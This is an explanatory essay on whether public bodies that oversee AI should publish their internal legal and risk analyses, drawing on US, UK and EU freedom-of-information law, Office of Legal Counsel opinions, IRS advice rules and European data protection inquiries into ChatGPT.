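# Should regulators publish their internal legal and risk analyses of AI systems?

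## What regulators write about AI systems, and who may see it

Public bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) write internal analyses before they make announcements. In these documents, staff assess what the law requires of a system, or how dangerous it is, for the body's own use. Some become public through freedom of information (FOI) laws, which give the public a right to request government records. The body mostly decides who else may read the rest.

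The question has become more pressing because governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before companies release them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent institute, NIST. Developers often give the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly.

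Most of what the testers conclude is not public. In June 2026, Hsiao wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, and Congress had been asking why since August. By contrast, the story notes, government researchers run crash tests on cars and share the data with the public.

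The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its budget is about eight times that of the US centre, and it publishes some of its findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that, in the autumn of 2026, the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

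AISI and CAISI are not regulators and cannot demand a model, block a release or fine a developer. The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August 2026, is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration has withheld key documents about the framework despite a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

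Although these two bodies have no legal powers, what they do with their results matters. They examine models with the safeguards off, which few people outside the companies can do, and their influence comes mostly from telling others what they find. Regulators that do have powers may come to rely on their results or copy their practices. Publication is riskier for the two bodies than for those regulators, because a company that dislikes a published result can refuse the next test. Experience from drug or vehicle regulation, where companies can't refuse, therefore applies to them only in part.

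### Five kinds of document

A general legal opinion answers a question of law for a whole class of cases. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU countries' data protection authorities, adopted one on how data protection law applies to AI models trained on personal data. Such an opinion need not name a company or contain trade secrets, so it is the easiest kind to publish. The main risk is to the body that issues it, if a court later interprets the law differently.

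A memo on one company applies the law or the evidence to a named firm, often using material the firm supplied in confidence. The staff who write it may recommend a course that their superiors reject. Some analyses of this kind are public. For example, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in April 2024, it posted a staff summary of the crashes it had reviewed and the pattern it saw in them.

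A technical test report records what a system did under set conditions. In November 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes published a joint report on their pre-deployment tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders can judge such a report only if it gives the tasks, the scores and the conditions, but some of those details may also help an attacker.

A risk assessment estimates how likely a future harm is and how bad it would be. The UK government published one on generative AI in October 2023, with a contribution from the intelligence agencies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called publishing it a highly unusual step.

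A reasoned decision is the formal text in which a regulator announces an outcome and explains it. The Dutch data protection authority issued one in 2024 when it fined Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online. Regulators often publish these decisions, which contain the reasons they are prepared to defend in court. Doubts, rejected options and weaknesses in the evidence tend to stay in staff memos.

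Some documents contain more than one kind of material. A test report may end with a page of risk judgement, and a memo on one company may contain ten pages of general law that would help everyone. A rule that treats each document as a single unit will handle such cases badly.

### What it can mean to publish

A body can publish the whole text of an analysis, a version with passages blacked out, or, least fully, a summary, which makes readers depend on what the body chose to include. It can also report its findings without naming the models, as AISI did in May 2024 when it gave results for five models identified only by colour. Anonymous results show how capable models are in general and spare the developers embarrassment, but customers cannot learn which model performed badly.

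Release can also be delayed for decades. In the US, the deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts written before a decision until they are 25 years old, according to Barczewski's (2024) guide for Congress, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. Most exceptions to public access in EU law last at most 30 years. Such periods may suit diplomatic papers, but a test report on an AI model loses most of its practical use within a year or two, so delaying its release for decades amounts to withholding it.

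In the narrowest form of release, regulators share their analyses only with other public bodies. CAISI did something like this in May 2026, when experts from across government could take part in its evaluations and gave feedback through an interagency task force. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) discusses the idea as "qualified transparency", which goes back to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Expert bodies get full access to a company's system and must keep what they learn confidential. Söderlund argues that the EU's AI Act implements this, though the Act relies heavily on companies' own internal checks and gives national authorities a very wide range of duties. Qualified transparency addresses company secrecy but leaves open who checks the expert body, since the public sees neither the system nor the analysis.

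Barczewski cites a US ruling that an agency loses the deliberative process privilege over a record when it voluntarily gives that record to an outsider. An agency's lawyer may therefore advise against showing a draft to a single trusted academic, even if the agency would be happy to share it. Courts have often been more lenient about records that went to Congress.

### The default rules

Access-to-records laws in the US, the UK and the EU protect much the same interests. The table lists the grounds for refusing access that matter most for analyses of AI systems.

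| Interest | US Freedom of Information Act | UK Freedom of Information Act | EU Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1: properly classified defence or foreign policy records | Section 24: information whose secrecy national security requires | Article 4(1): public security, defence, international relations |
| Company information | Exemption 4: trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside government | Section 41: information received in confidence; section 43: trade secrets and commercial interests | Article 4(2): commercial interests, including intellectual property |
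| Legal advice | Exemption 5: internal memos that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain | Section 42: legal professional privilege | Article 4(2): court proceedings and legal advice |
| Internal debate | Exemption 5 again, through the deliberative process privilege | Section 35: the making of government policy; section 36: frank advice and the conduct of public affairs | Article 4(3): documents for internal use |
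| Investigations | Exemption 7: law enforcement records, if release would cause one of several listed harms | Sections 30 and 31: investigations and law enforcement | Article 4(2): inspections, investigations and audits |
| Secrecy under another law | Exemption 3: records that another statute protects | Section 44: legal bans on disclosure | No separate exception |

The grounds look alike, but what an agency must do when one of them applies differs a great deal.

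The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish some records without waiting for a request, which is called proactive publication. These records include final opinions in individual cases, policy statements and staff manuals that affect the public, and records that people have already requested three times. They also include working law, which is reasoning that an agency applies as its rule, even if it began as advice. Anyone may request other records without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to say what it will release.

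The US exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not, on their own, require it to. Since 2016 the agency has also needed to foresee some actual harm from release, unless another law forbids disclosure. It must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Officials have less choice over company data, because the Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or White House units that only advise, and courts have placed the National Security Council outside it. CAISI is still part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials quoted by ABC News described a request that its staff report informally to a White House office. Analysis that ends up in a purely advisory unit there would be harder to obtain.

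The UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* divides its exemptions into absolute and qualified ones. The *List of exemptions* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, shows which are which. An authority can refuse a request under an absolute exemption without weighing anything further, but under a qualified one it must apply the public interest test and release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Among the UK grounds in the table, sections 41 and 44 are absolute, though a strong public interest can still defeat a claim under section 41 that release would breach confidence. Another absolute exemption, section 23, covers anything that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them, which could include a test report that draws on their work.

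Sections 35 and 36 matter most for internal analysis. Section 35 covers information that relates to the making of government policy, without any proof of harm, though the public interest test still applies. Section 36 requires a "qualified person", normally a minister if the authority is a government department, to reasonably believe that release would be likely to inhibit frank advice or otherwise damage the conduct of public affairs. One AI test report could easily fall under several qualified exemptions at once. The ICO's *The public interest test* describes a court ruling that allowed authorities to add up the public interests in maintaining each exemption, which makes refusal easier. The Commissioner disagreed with the ruling and obtained permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

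Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), an institution must refuse access when one of the exceptions applies. The exceptions in Article 4(2) and 4(3) give way to an overriding public interest in disclosure, but those in Article 4(1) allow no balancing. The threshold for protecting internal opinions is higher, since release must "seriously undermine" the institution's decision-making, but the protection can continue after the decision. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this to a report in which European Commission officials had reviewed their own handling of a merger, after a court had annulled the Commission's ban on it. The judges wanted specific reasons why release would still do serious damage once the case was over. The public-interest override may make little difference. The article *Anaemic existence of the overriding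 public interest in disclosure* argues that the Court's reading has in effect left EU officials as the only judges of whether such an interest exists.

The Regulation binds the EU institutions, including the Commission's AI Office. Each EU country's data protection authority is subject to that country's own access law, so two authorities with nearly identical files on the same chatbot may have to respond differently to a request for them.

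### Six claims, and what would test them

Supporters of publication mostly rely on three claims about its effects, and opponents rely on three others. Evidence can count for or against each of the six.

Supporters of publication say it prevents duplicated work. Several authorities often study the same model, and every data protection authority in the EU faces the same questions about training data. If the supporters are right, later opinions and test plans should reuse earlier ones, and authorities should open fewer parallel inquiries. The argument is weaker if authorities redo the analysis anyway, because their laws differ or because the developer has already replaced the model. Regulators could also get most of the benefit from a confidential exchange, so the case for full publication depends on how useful it is to companies, courts, and the authorities of countries not invited to join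 the exchange.

Outside scrutiny is supposed to improve the analysis and give companies a reason to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues in this spirit that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on trust in institutions alone. Evidence of these benefits would include cases where outsiders found an error in a released analysis and the body that released it made a correction, or where a company fixed a fault after the public learned of it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines public evidence of how companies respond to evaluations. This is the right kind of evidence, but it will miss how companies responded to unpublished results. Leaks and court-ordered releases are a useful check because the body did not choose which documents came out. If those documents are no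 worse than the ones it published willingly, there is less for scrutiny to correct.

Lawyers argue that publication makes regulators more predictable. A company that can read how a regulator reasons can comply before anyone investigates it, and a citizen can tell whether the regulator treats like cases alike. US law applies the same idea by generally barring an agency from relying on an unpublished policy or staff manual against someone who had no notice of it. Evidence for the argument would be companies that changed a product because of a published analysis, or fewer disputes over points that such an analysis had settled. The argument would be weaker if regulators regularly departed from what they published, or if their analyses were too tied to one set of facts to guide anyone else.

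The argument against publication most particular to AI is that it can help people do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of the forms Bostrom distinguishes fit a test report closely. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is a data hazard, because the harm comes from the specific content. The bare finding that a model can help with a certain kind of attack is an idea hazard, because it may be all that a skilled person needs. A report that ranks attacks by how well they worked creates an attention hazard, even if every attack on the list is already known, because attackers no longer have to search for the most effective ones.

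Redaction works well for data hazards but badly for the others. A regulator can easily remove a prompt from a report, but cannot remove the finding and still have a report. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. The clearest evidence that publication helps attackers would be an attack that investigators traced to a published analysis. Attackers seldom reveal what they read, so the absence of known cases proves little, especially where governments have published little. A more practical test is for experts to judge how much a document adds to what the developer and academic researchers have already made public.

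Litigation exposure is easier to measure, because lawsuits leave records. A published memo can help a company challenge the regulator's decision, and it can help injured people sue the company. Researchers could test whether publication adds to this exposure by finding court filings that quote such memos and checking whether the memos changed the result. If the parties would have obtained the same memo through court procedures, publication added little exposure. Added exposure is not always harmful, because a memo showing that a regulator broke the law, or that a company ignored a known defect, ought to be available to a court.

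The last objection is the chilling effect, the claim that officials write less, or less frankly, when they expect publication. Section 36 of the UK Act puts a version of this claim into law, and the ICO's *Section 36* quotes the wording on "the free and frank provision of advice". The law blog Panopticon reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions relied on that section when it refused to release planning and risk documents for a large, long-running project. British practice separates the chilling effect from the need for a "safe space" to debate a decision before making it. The Commissioner's guidance on section 35 covers both, according to Local Government Lawyer. The need for a safe space usually fades once the decision is announced, whereas the chilling effect concerns future advice and has no obvious end date.

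The claim that publication makes officials less frank is the hardest of the six to test, because the officials who make it have an interest in secrecy and are often the only witnesses. Better evidence would come from comparing the documents a body wrote before and after a disclosure rule took effect, or from comparing similar bodies under different rules. Frank, self-critical papers from bodies that routinely publish would count against the claim. Even a careful comparison can miss the effect, though, because an official who fears publication may raise awkward points in a meeting instead of writing them down.

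## US Justice Department legal opinions and the rule against secret law

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the US Justice Department, writes legal opinions for the president and federal agencies. Agencies treat these opinions as binding, and the office mostly decides which ones the public may read. Campaigners have spent more than a decade in court trying to get more of them published. Their cases, and an older one about labour disputes, largely determine which internal legal analysis any US agency must publish, including analysis of AI systems.

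### How the office works and what it publishes

The Attorney General has advised the president and department heads on the law since 1789, and now delegates that job to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). An agency normally sends its question with a memo giving its own view. If two agencies disagree, each submits a memo. OLC lawyers draft an answer, colleagues review it, and the signed opinion goes back to whoever asked. In *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA disputes, gave examples of subjects OLC has addressed, including the interrogation of terrorism suspects, drone strikes on US citizens abroad and federal benefits for the children of same-sex couples.

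Agencies follow OLC's opinions by custom, which OLC reinforces by asking for a written promise to comply before it issues an opinion. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), the office's guidance to its lawyers, says that many of the questions are new and unlikely to reach a court. In those cases, OLC's answer may be the final word on what the law means.

Under the same guidance, the lawyers who worked on an opinion recommend whether to publish it, and a committee that includes at least one career attorney considers their recommendation. If the committee favours publication, it asks the agency that requested the opinion, and any others with a stake, whether they object, and then decides. The office presumes that it should publish significant opinions, a practice that the 2010 guidance put in writing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. Significance depends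 partly on whether the question is likely to come up again. The office will still withhold an opinion to protect national security, law enforcement, internal deliberation or the confidentiality of legal advice. A 2022 addendum commits it to posting opinions quickly, before anyone requests them.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) withholds, because they have no complete list of its opinions. First Branch Forecast's *39% of Office of Legal Counsel Opinions Kept from the Public* (2012) reported a count by the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, which found that the department had kept 201 of the 509 opinions OLC issued between 1998 and 2012 off its website. The share withheld varied widely between administrations. By January 2005 the office had posted 20 of the 187 opinions from George W. Bush's first term. It posted 54 of 98 from his second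 term, and 40 of 63 from Barack Obama's presidency up to March 2012. The foundation asked the department to identify 163 of the missing opinions by title and got no reply, so it could not tell how important they were.

OLC's online database now holds about 1,400 opinions, according to *The OLC's Opinions*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The institute also obtained OLC's own indexes of unclassified opinions through a lawsuit. The indexes for 1945 to 1958 alone list more than a thousand titles (Ernst 2021, *Office of Legal Counsel Indicies Published*). These counts exclude the advice that OLC frequently gives orally or by email.

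### Working law

The legal argument for releasing more of these opinions starts with the Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975). The National Labor Relations Board rules on unfair labour practices, but a worker, union or employer who alleges one must first persuade the Board's General Counsel to file a complaint. If the General Counsel refuses, the case ends, because nobody can review the refusal. Staff in Washington used memos to tell regional offices whether to file a complaint or dismiss the charge, and why. In 1971, the retailer Sears requested several years of these memos on certain bargaining questions, arguing that they were the only source of the agency's law on some issues.

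The agency relied on Exemption 5, so the Court examined the privileges that an agency could claim in a lawsuit. One was the deliberative process privilege, which exists so that fear of disclosure doesn't discourage advice. The justices reasoned that this concern applies to documents written before a decision, since a document explaining a decision already made can hardly affect the decision's quality. The public also has a much stronger interest in the reasons an agency acted on than in the reasons it rejected. The Court called the reasons behind an adopted policy the agency's "working law" and read FOIA's publication duties as showing that Congress strongly disliked secret law.

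The Court required disclosure of memos that told a regional office to dismiss a charge. The General Counsel's decision bound the regional director and ended the matter for the person who brought the charge, so for that person the memo contained the law. The Court also classed such memos as final opinions, which agencies must publish without waiting for a request.

A memo that told the regional office to file a complaint stayed protected. Filing a complaint starts a case in which the General Counsel's reasoning will come out and the Board, and perhaps the courts, will settle the law. The memo is also likely to contain the lawyer's theory of the case or settlement advice, which the separate attorney work product privilege protects. The justices admitted that this was a close call, because a memo ordering a complaint also explains a decision already made. They protected it only because the General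 Counsel then had to argue the case.

The NLRB still posts its dismissal memos on its *Advice Memos* page under the ruling, but it has not always released them promptly. Its list shows 2009 release dates for memos that staff wrote in December 1996 and January 1997. A company hoping to learn from those memos how the agency reads the law would have waited about 12 years.

### Why most OLC opinions fall outside the rule

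Agencies treat OLC opinions as binding, which seems to make them strong candidates for working law. The D.C. Circuit has rejected that argument three times, reasoning that OLC interprets the law for an agency but does not make the agency's decisions.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sought an OLC opinion about how the FBI gathered information. The D.C. Circuit (2014) held that the opinion was advice because it described what the FBI could lawfully do and left the FBI free not to do it. According to Courthouse News, the court also found that the FBI had never adopted the opinion's reasoning, although an inspector general had mentioned the opinion and a congressional committee had asked about it.

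Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, then sued for all of OLC's formal written opinions and lost by two votes to one in 2019. The majority held that an opinion becomes working law only when an agency adopts it, and that a requester must offer facts suggesting that this has happened. That is hard to do when the requester does not know what an opinion is about, or even that it exists. In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2019), which asked the full court to reconsider, CREW argued that the opinions were the kind of law that agencies must publish.

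Campaign for Accountability, another watchdog group, sought narrower categories of opinions: those that settle disputes between agencies, concern private rights, or interpret duties an agency cannot avoid. In 2024, a district court ruled for the group on opinions that settle disputes between agencies, reasoning that OLC handles those disputes much as a court would. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in October 2025, writing that an OLC opinion does not order anyone to do anything and mostly concerns future conduct. It cited a 1989 opinion that told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) it could choose any of three readings of a clean air provision. The group also argued that agencies adopt an opinion in advance when they promise to follow it. The court answered that adoption depends on what an agency does with advice after receiving it.

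This works well for an opinion that offers a choice, but less well when OLC tells an agency that a plan is illegal. The agency then has no choice to make, and if it quietly drops the plan, a requester may have no later action to point to as adoption. Alex Abdo, who argued the case for Campaign for Accountability, objected that in a democracy "the public should know what the law is", according to the Knight Institute's *Court Rules Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel Is Not Required to*. The ruling still leaves room for requests for a single opinion that an agency has demonstrably applied.

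### Draft findings of risk

In 2021 the Supreme Court applied the same privilege to scientific risk findings. EPA had proposed a rule on the structures that draw in cooling water for industrial equipment, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. Two wildlife agencies had to assess whether the rule would endanger protected species, and in 2013 their staff drafted opinions finding that it would. Senior officials did not approve the drafts or send them to EPA, and discussions continued. EPA changed the rule, and in 2014 the agencies issued a final opinion that found no such danger. The environmental group Sierra Club asked for the 2013 drafts.

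The justices ruled seven to two that the agencies could withhold the drafts. *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling in United States Fish & Wildlife*, a Department of Justice guide for federal agencies, explains that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled view and it has legal consequences. A document is not final merely because nothing came after it, since agencies abandon some proposals. The drafts may have led EPA to change course, but that was a practical consequence rather than a legal one, so it did not make them final.

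Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought that even a draft finding of danger left EPA with so few options that it worked much like a final one. Critics quoted by Courthouse News said the ruling would make it easier for political appointees to interfere with scientific decisions in secret. But according to the ABA Journal, the Court said that an agency could not hide a functionally final decision by calling it a draft.

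The ruling bears directly on pre-deployment evaluation. If government testers drafted a report that an unreleased model was dangerous, and the developer fixed the fault before anyone signed the report, the draft would probably stay secret for the same reason as the wildlife findings. The public would then see only the final, reassuring version and have no record that the testing had achieved anything.

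An agency must also be accurate about which decision its advice concerned. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered a 2019 memo that advised Attorney General William Barr on the evidence that President Donald Trump had obstructed justice. The department had described the memo as advice on whether to prosecute. But its own policy already ruled out charging a sitting president, so no such decision was pending, and the memo was about what to tell the public. The judges said the department might have been able to justify withholding the memo on that basis, but it had not made the argument in time and had to release the document.

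### Losing protection by relying on advice

Protected advice can lose its protection through later use, most simply when officials expressly adopt or incorporate it in a written decision. In Sears, the Court held that a memo adopted this way loses the protection of Exemption 5, though other exemptions, such as the one for law enforcement files, may still apply. Agreeing with a memo's conclusion is not enough, because the decision-maker may have had other reasons.

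An agency's public statements can also oblige it to release a legal opinion. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that state and local police could enforce certain civil immigration laws. The Attorney General and senior aides repeatedly cited this advice to reassure police forces and the public. In *National Council of La Raza v. Department of Justice* (2005), the federal appeals court in New York held that the department had adopted the memo's reasoning and had to release it.

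The same court ordered the release of much of an OLC memo on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen who died in a drone strike in Yemen in 2011. By then, officials had defended such strikes in speeches, and the government had released a white paper containing much the same analysis. David Barron, then acting head of OLC, signed the OLC memo on 16 July 2010, the same day as the guidance that set out the presumption of publication.

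Under these cases, an official who says only that the lawyers approved a policy can probably keep the advice secret, while one who explains the lawyers' reasoning may have to release it. The rule stops an agency from quoting the helpful parts of its legal advice and withholding the rest, but it may also discourage officials from giving explanations that citizens would find useful.

Publishing a final document does not usually require the government to release the material behind it. In 1997, the D.C. Circuit held that the White House's release of its final report on a cabinet member did not end protection for the documents staff wrote while preparing it. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose, because disclosing one piece of legal advice can also end protection for other communications on the same subject. A regulator that wants to publish its legal views would therefore be safer writing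 a separate public opinion than releasing its lawyers' advice.

### The 2016 amendments

The foreseeable harm test that Congress added in 2016 made Exemption 5 harder to use, because agencies may now have to release a record even if it meets every condition for the deliberative process privilege.

The courts have required the government to explain specifically how disclosure would cause harm, but they have not made this very hard to do. In *Machado Amadis v. Department of State* (2020), the D.C. Circuit accepted that releasing junior lawyers' recommendations on FOIA appeals would discourage frank discussion, because the government had tied that claim to the particular forms at issue. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), which concerned records about agents who posed as journalists, the same court let the FBI withhold emails that senior officials had exchanged during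 the public controversy, because the harm was plain from the context. It rejected general statements about candour for most of the other records, including a draft inspector general's report.

An agency sued for a legal memo must explain what kind of advice would suffer if the memo were released, and why, though judges have little evidence to check that prediction. Listing the memo with an exemption number in the agency's Vaughn index, the document that describes each withheld record, is not enough.

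The same amendments introduced a 25-year limit on the deliberative process privilege. The Knight Institute used that limit to obtain old OLC opinions, some of them on presidential war powers. Other privileges have no such limit, so a lawyer's memo can in principle stay protected for longer.

### What happened when Congress required publication

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, is subject to a much stricter rule. Its Office of Chief Counsel advises field staff on how tax law applies to their cases. Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher, sued to obtain such memos. In *Tax Analysts v. IRS* (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that the memos' legal conclusions were agency law because field staff routinely relied on them, even though they were not formally binding. The court still cites the case as an example of advice that became working law through use.

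Congress then amended the tax code in 1998 to require the IRS to publish written advice from its national office to field staff when that advice interprets tax law or states the agency's position on it. The IRS first removes names and other identifying details, and it may also remove passages that a FOIA exemption covers, such as litigation strategy. If the advice concerns a particular taxpayer, the IRS shows that taxpayer the proposed version, and the taxpayer can ask the Tax Court to order further deletions. Neither the IRS nor a taxpayer may cite the advice as precedent, so the agency can publish a view on one set of facts without committing itself in later cases.

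Chief Counsel's lawyers kept writing advice, and the IRS has continued to release it. That counts against the strongest version of the candour objection, that lawyers will stop putting advice in writing if they expect it to be published. It is weaker evidence on whether they became more guarded. The agency tried to withhold some advice by exempting anything that took a lawyer less than two hours to prepare, much of it email. Tax Analysts sued again, and in 2007 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the statute contained no such exception. If the publication rule had covered only formal documents, staff could easily have avoided it by giving advice informally.

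The IRS model suits AI regulation in some respects. Many companies will ask whether the same statute covers similar products, and an agency could answer them all by publishing one memo without names. This approach would work poorly for memos about frontier models. A taxpayer is one of millions, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a reader could often identify the developer from the technical description alone.

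### The argument over candour

In its 2010 guidance, OLC defends withholding opinions with the example of an agency that proposes an action, learns that it would be illegal and drops it. OLC argues that if it routinely published such opinions, officials might stop asking for advice early on, fail to learn that a plan is illegal, and act unlawfully more often. The argument is serious, but it doesn't justify everything OLC withholds, because it gives no reason to withhold an opinion that approved something the government then did.

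For opinions of that kind, critics can cite the Sears decision. The justices thought advisers were unlikely to hold back for fear that their advice would become public if adopted. They reasoned that the agency has to defend any reasoning it adopts, and that most staff are pleased when people learn their suggestion was adopted. This argument assumes that the advice was sound, and an adviser who approved something controversial may be less pleased.

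Critics also say that the office withholds harmless material. The Project On Government Oversight's *Office of Legal Counsel Publishes New "Secret Law" Opinions* describes four opinions that OLC released after the group appealed against a refusal. The group was surprised at how little in them had ever needed protection. Four opinions are a small sample, and OLC chose to release them, so they may have been less sensitive than those it still withholds. Still, they suggest that OLC did not always weigh the harm of disclosure carefully before withholding an opinion. In its guidance, OLC says it will not withhold opinions merely to avoid embarrassment or hide errors, but outsiders cannot verify this for unreleased opinions.

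The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure but cannot require them. Its 2023 recommendation, *Proactive Disclosure of Agency Legal Materials*, urged Congress to state more clearly which legal materials agencies must publish and where. Clearer categories would spare the public from having to prove, one document at a time, that an agency has adopted a legal opinion.

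### One memo under the rules

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI chatbot that suggests changes to patients' medication. A staff lawyer at the federal agency that regulates medical devices writes a memo concluding that the chatbot is not a device, so the statute does not cover it.

While the agency's director is still considering the question, the deliberative process privilege protects the memo. If someone requests the memo, the agency must explain what harm its release would do and release any facts it can reasonably separate from the advice. If the company withdraws the chatbot before the director decides, the memo remains protected, as the draft wildlife findings did.

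Now suppose a patient complains and the director closes the case with a letter that cites "the reasons in the staff memo". By citing the memo, the director has adopted it, and the agency can no longer use Exemption 5 to withhold it. If the letter says only that the agency will take no action, the law is less clear. The patient could argue that the memo explains a final refusal, as the labour board's dismissal memos did. The agency would reply that the director might have had other reasons, such as a lack of staff, and that it can reopen the case at any time. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether its rule extends to ordinary prosecutors who decline to bring a case.

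Over the following year, staff use the memo to turn away complaints about ten similar chatbots. The memo is now working law, even if its first page is marked as confidential advice. The agency should post it online without waiting for a request. Until it does, it generally cannot use the memo against anyone who had no notice of it. Publication is also most useful at this stage, because other developers need to know where the boundary lies and patients need to know that nobody is checking these products.

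The director might instead reject the memo, decide that the statute does cover the chatbot, and sue the company. As rejected advice, the memo would remain protected under FOIA. The company would want it because it shows that the agency's own lawyer agreed with the company. A judge could still order the agency to disclose it in the lawsuit, where a party's particular need can outweigh the privilege.

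If the memo had come from OLC, the agency would have followed it by custom, but the memo would have become working law only once the agency applied it. In every version, FOIA's exemption for confidential business information could still cover what the company had told the agency about how its chatbot works, so the published memo might give the legal reasoning in full but black out some of the facts the agency applied it to.

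## European data protection authorities and generative AI

The experience of Europe's data protection authorities directly tests two of the arguments for publication, that it saves regulators work and that it makes the law predictable. From 2023, several of them examined the same product, ChatGPT, under the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about people.

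Each EU country has its own authority, and the GDPR divides cases between them. A company deals chiefly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU base, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. A company with no EU base must answer to each national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU base when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### Italy's order and the inquiries that followed

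The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, acted first. On 30 March 2023 its president issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. The president also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages.

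On 11 April, in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, including publishing a notice about training, letting people object to the use of their data, and running an information campaign in the Italian media. On 28 April, OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven.

Some of the changes reached people outside Italy. The Garante had asked for an objection tool for people connecting from Italy. According to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, the company told the authority that European users could use the tool it had built. The age-verification system was only for Italy. One regulator's published demands can therefore affect users in other countries, but the company decides which changes to extend.

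Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries in quick succession in the spring of 2023, according to *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), from the Cross-Border Data Forum. The French authority had received at least five complaints, and the Polish case began with a security researcher's complaint about false biographical details. OpenAI told Italy's Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer many authorities very quickly. OpenAI had reason to stress this burden because it faced a fine, but the number of inquiries supports its claim. Italy's public order probably encouraged more parallel work among authorities at first.

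By March 2026, the Garante was the only authority that had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The Forum's commentator recalled an official from another country saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that their own decision was ready and would appear imminently, but it was never published. If the official was right, that authority finished a legal analysis of ChatGPT that the public cannot read.

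### The taskforce report

In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board created a taskforce to coordinate the authorities' work on ChatGPT, and in May 2024 it published the *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). Investigations were still open, so the members offered only "preliminary views" and stated that these did not prejudge any authority's own analysis.

The report divides OpenAI's use of data into stages, from collecting web pages to training on users' conversations, so that authorities can assess the legal basis for each. An annex gives the common questionnaire that the members drew up for their dealings with the company, which lets outsiders see which questions the regulators thought important. The taskforce did not publish OpenAI's answers or any authority's findings about them, so outsiders could not judge how well OpenAI had answered.

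The taskforce was clearest on false statements about people. It found that warning users that ChatGPT may be wrong helps them but is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

The Garante used this passage six months later, when it summarised the taskforce's reasoning, described the legal question as far from settled, and sent that part of its case to Ireland, where OpenAI had by then set up a base. The report saved the Garante from building its own argument, but did not lead to a decision. Companies' lawyers also read the report. The law firm William Fry told readers in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that it gave early indications of where the Board was heading.

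Publishing views on an ongoing investigation can lead to accusations that a regulator has prejudged the case. The taskforce report does not seem to have caused harm here. When OpenAI later challenged the Italian fine, the judge did not mention the report in the reasons for the ruling.

### Does a language model contain personal data?

The authorities disagreed in public about the more basic question of whether the GDPR covers a finished model trained on personal data. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a teacher, Elena Rossi, won a chess tournament in 2019, and a company trains a language model on the article. The article is personal data because it is about a person whom readers can identify. Regulators agree that the GDPR covers collecting the article and training on it.

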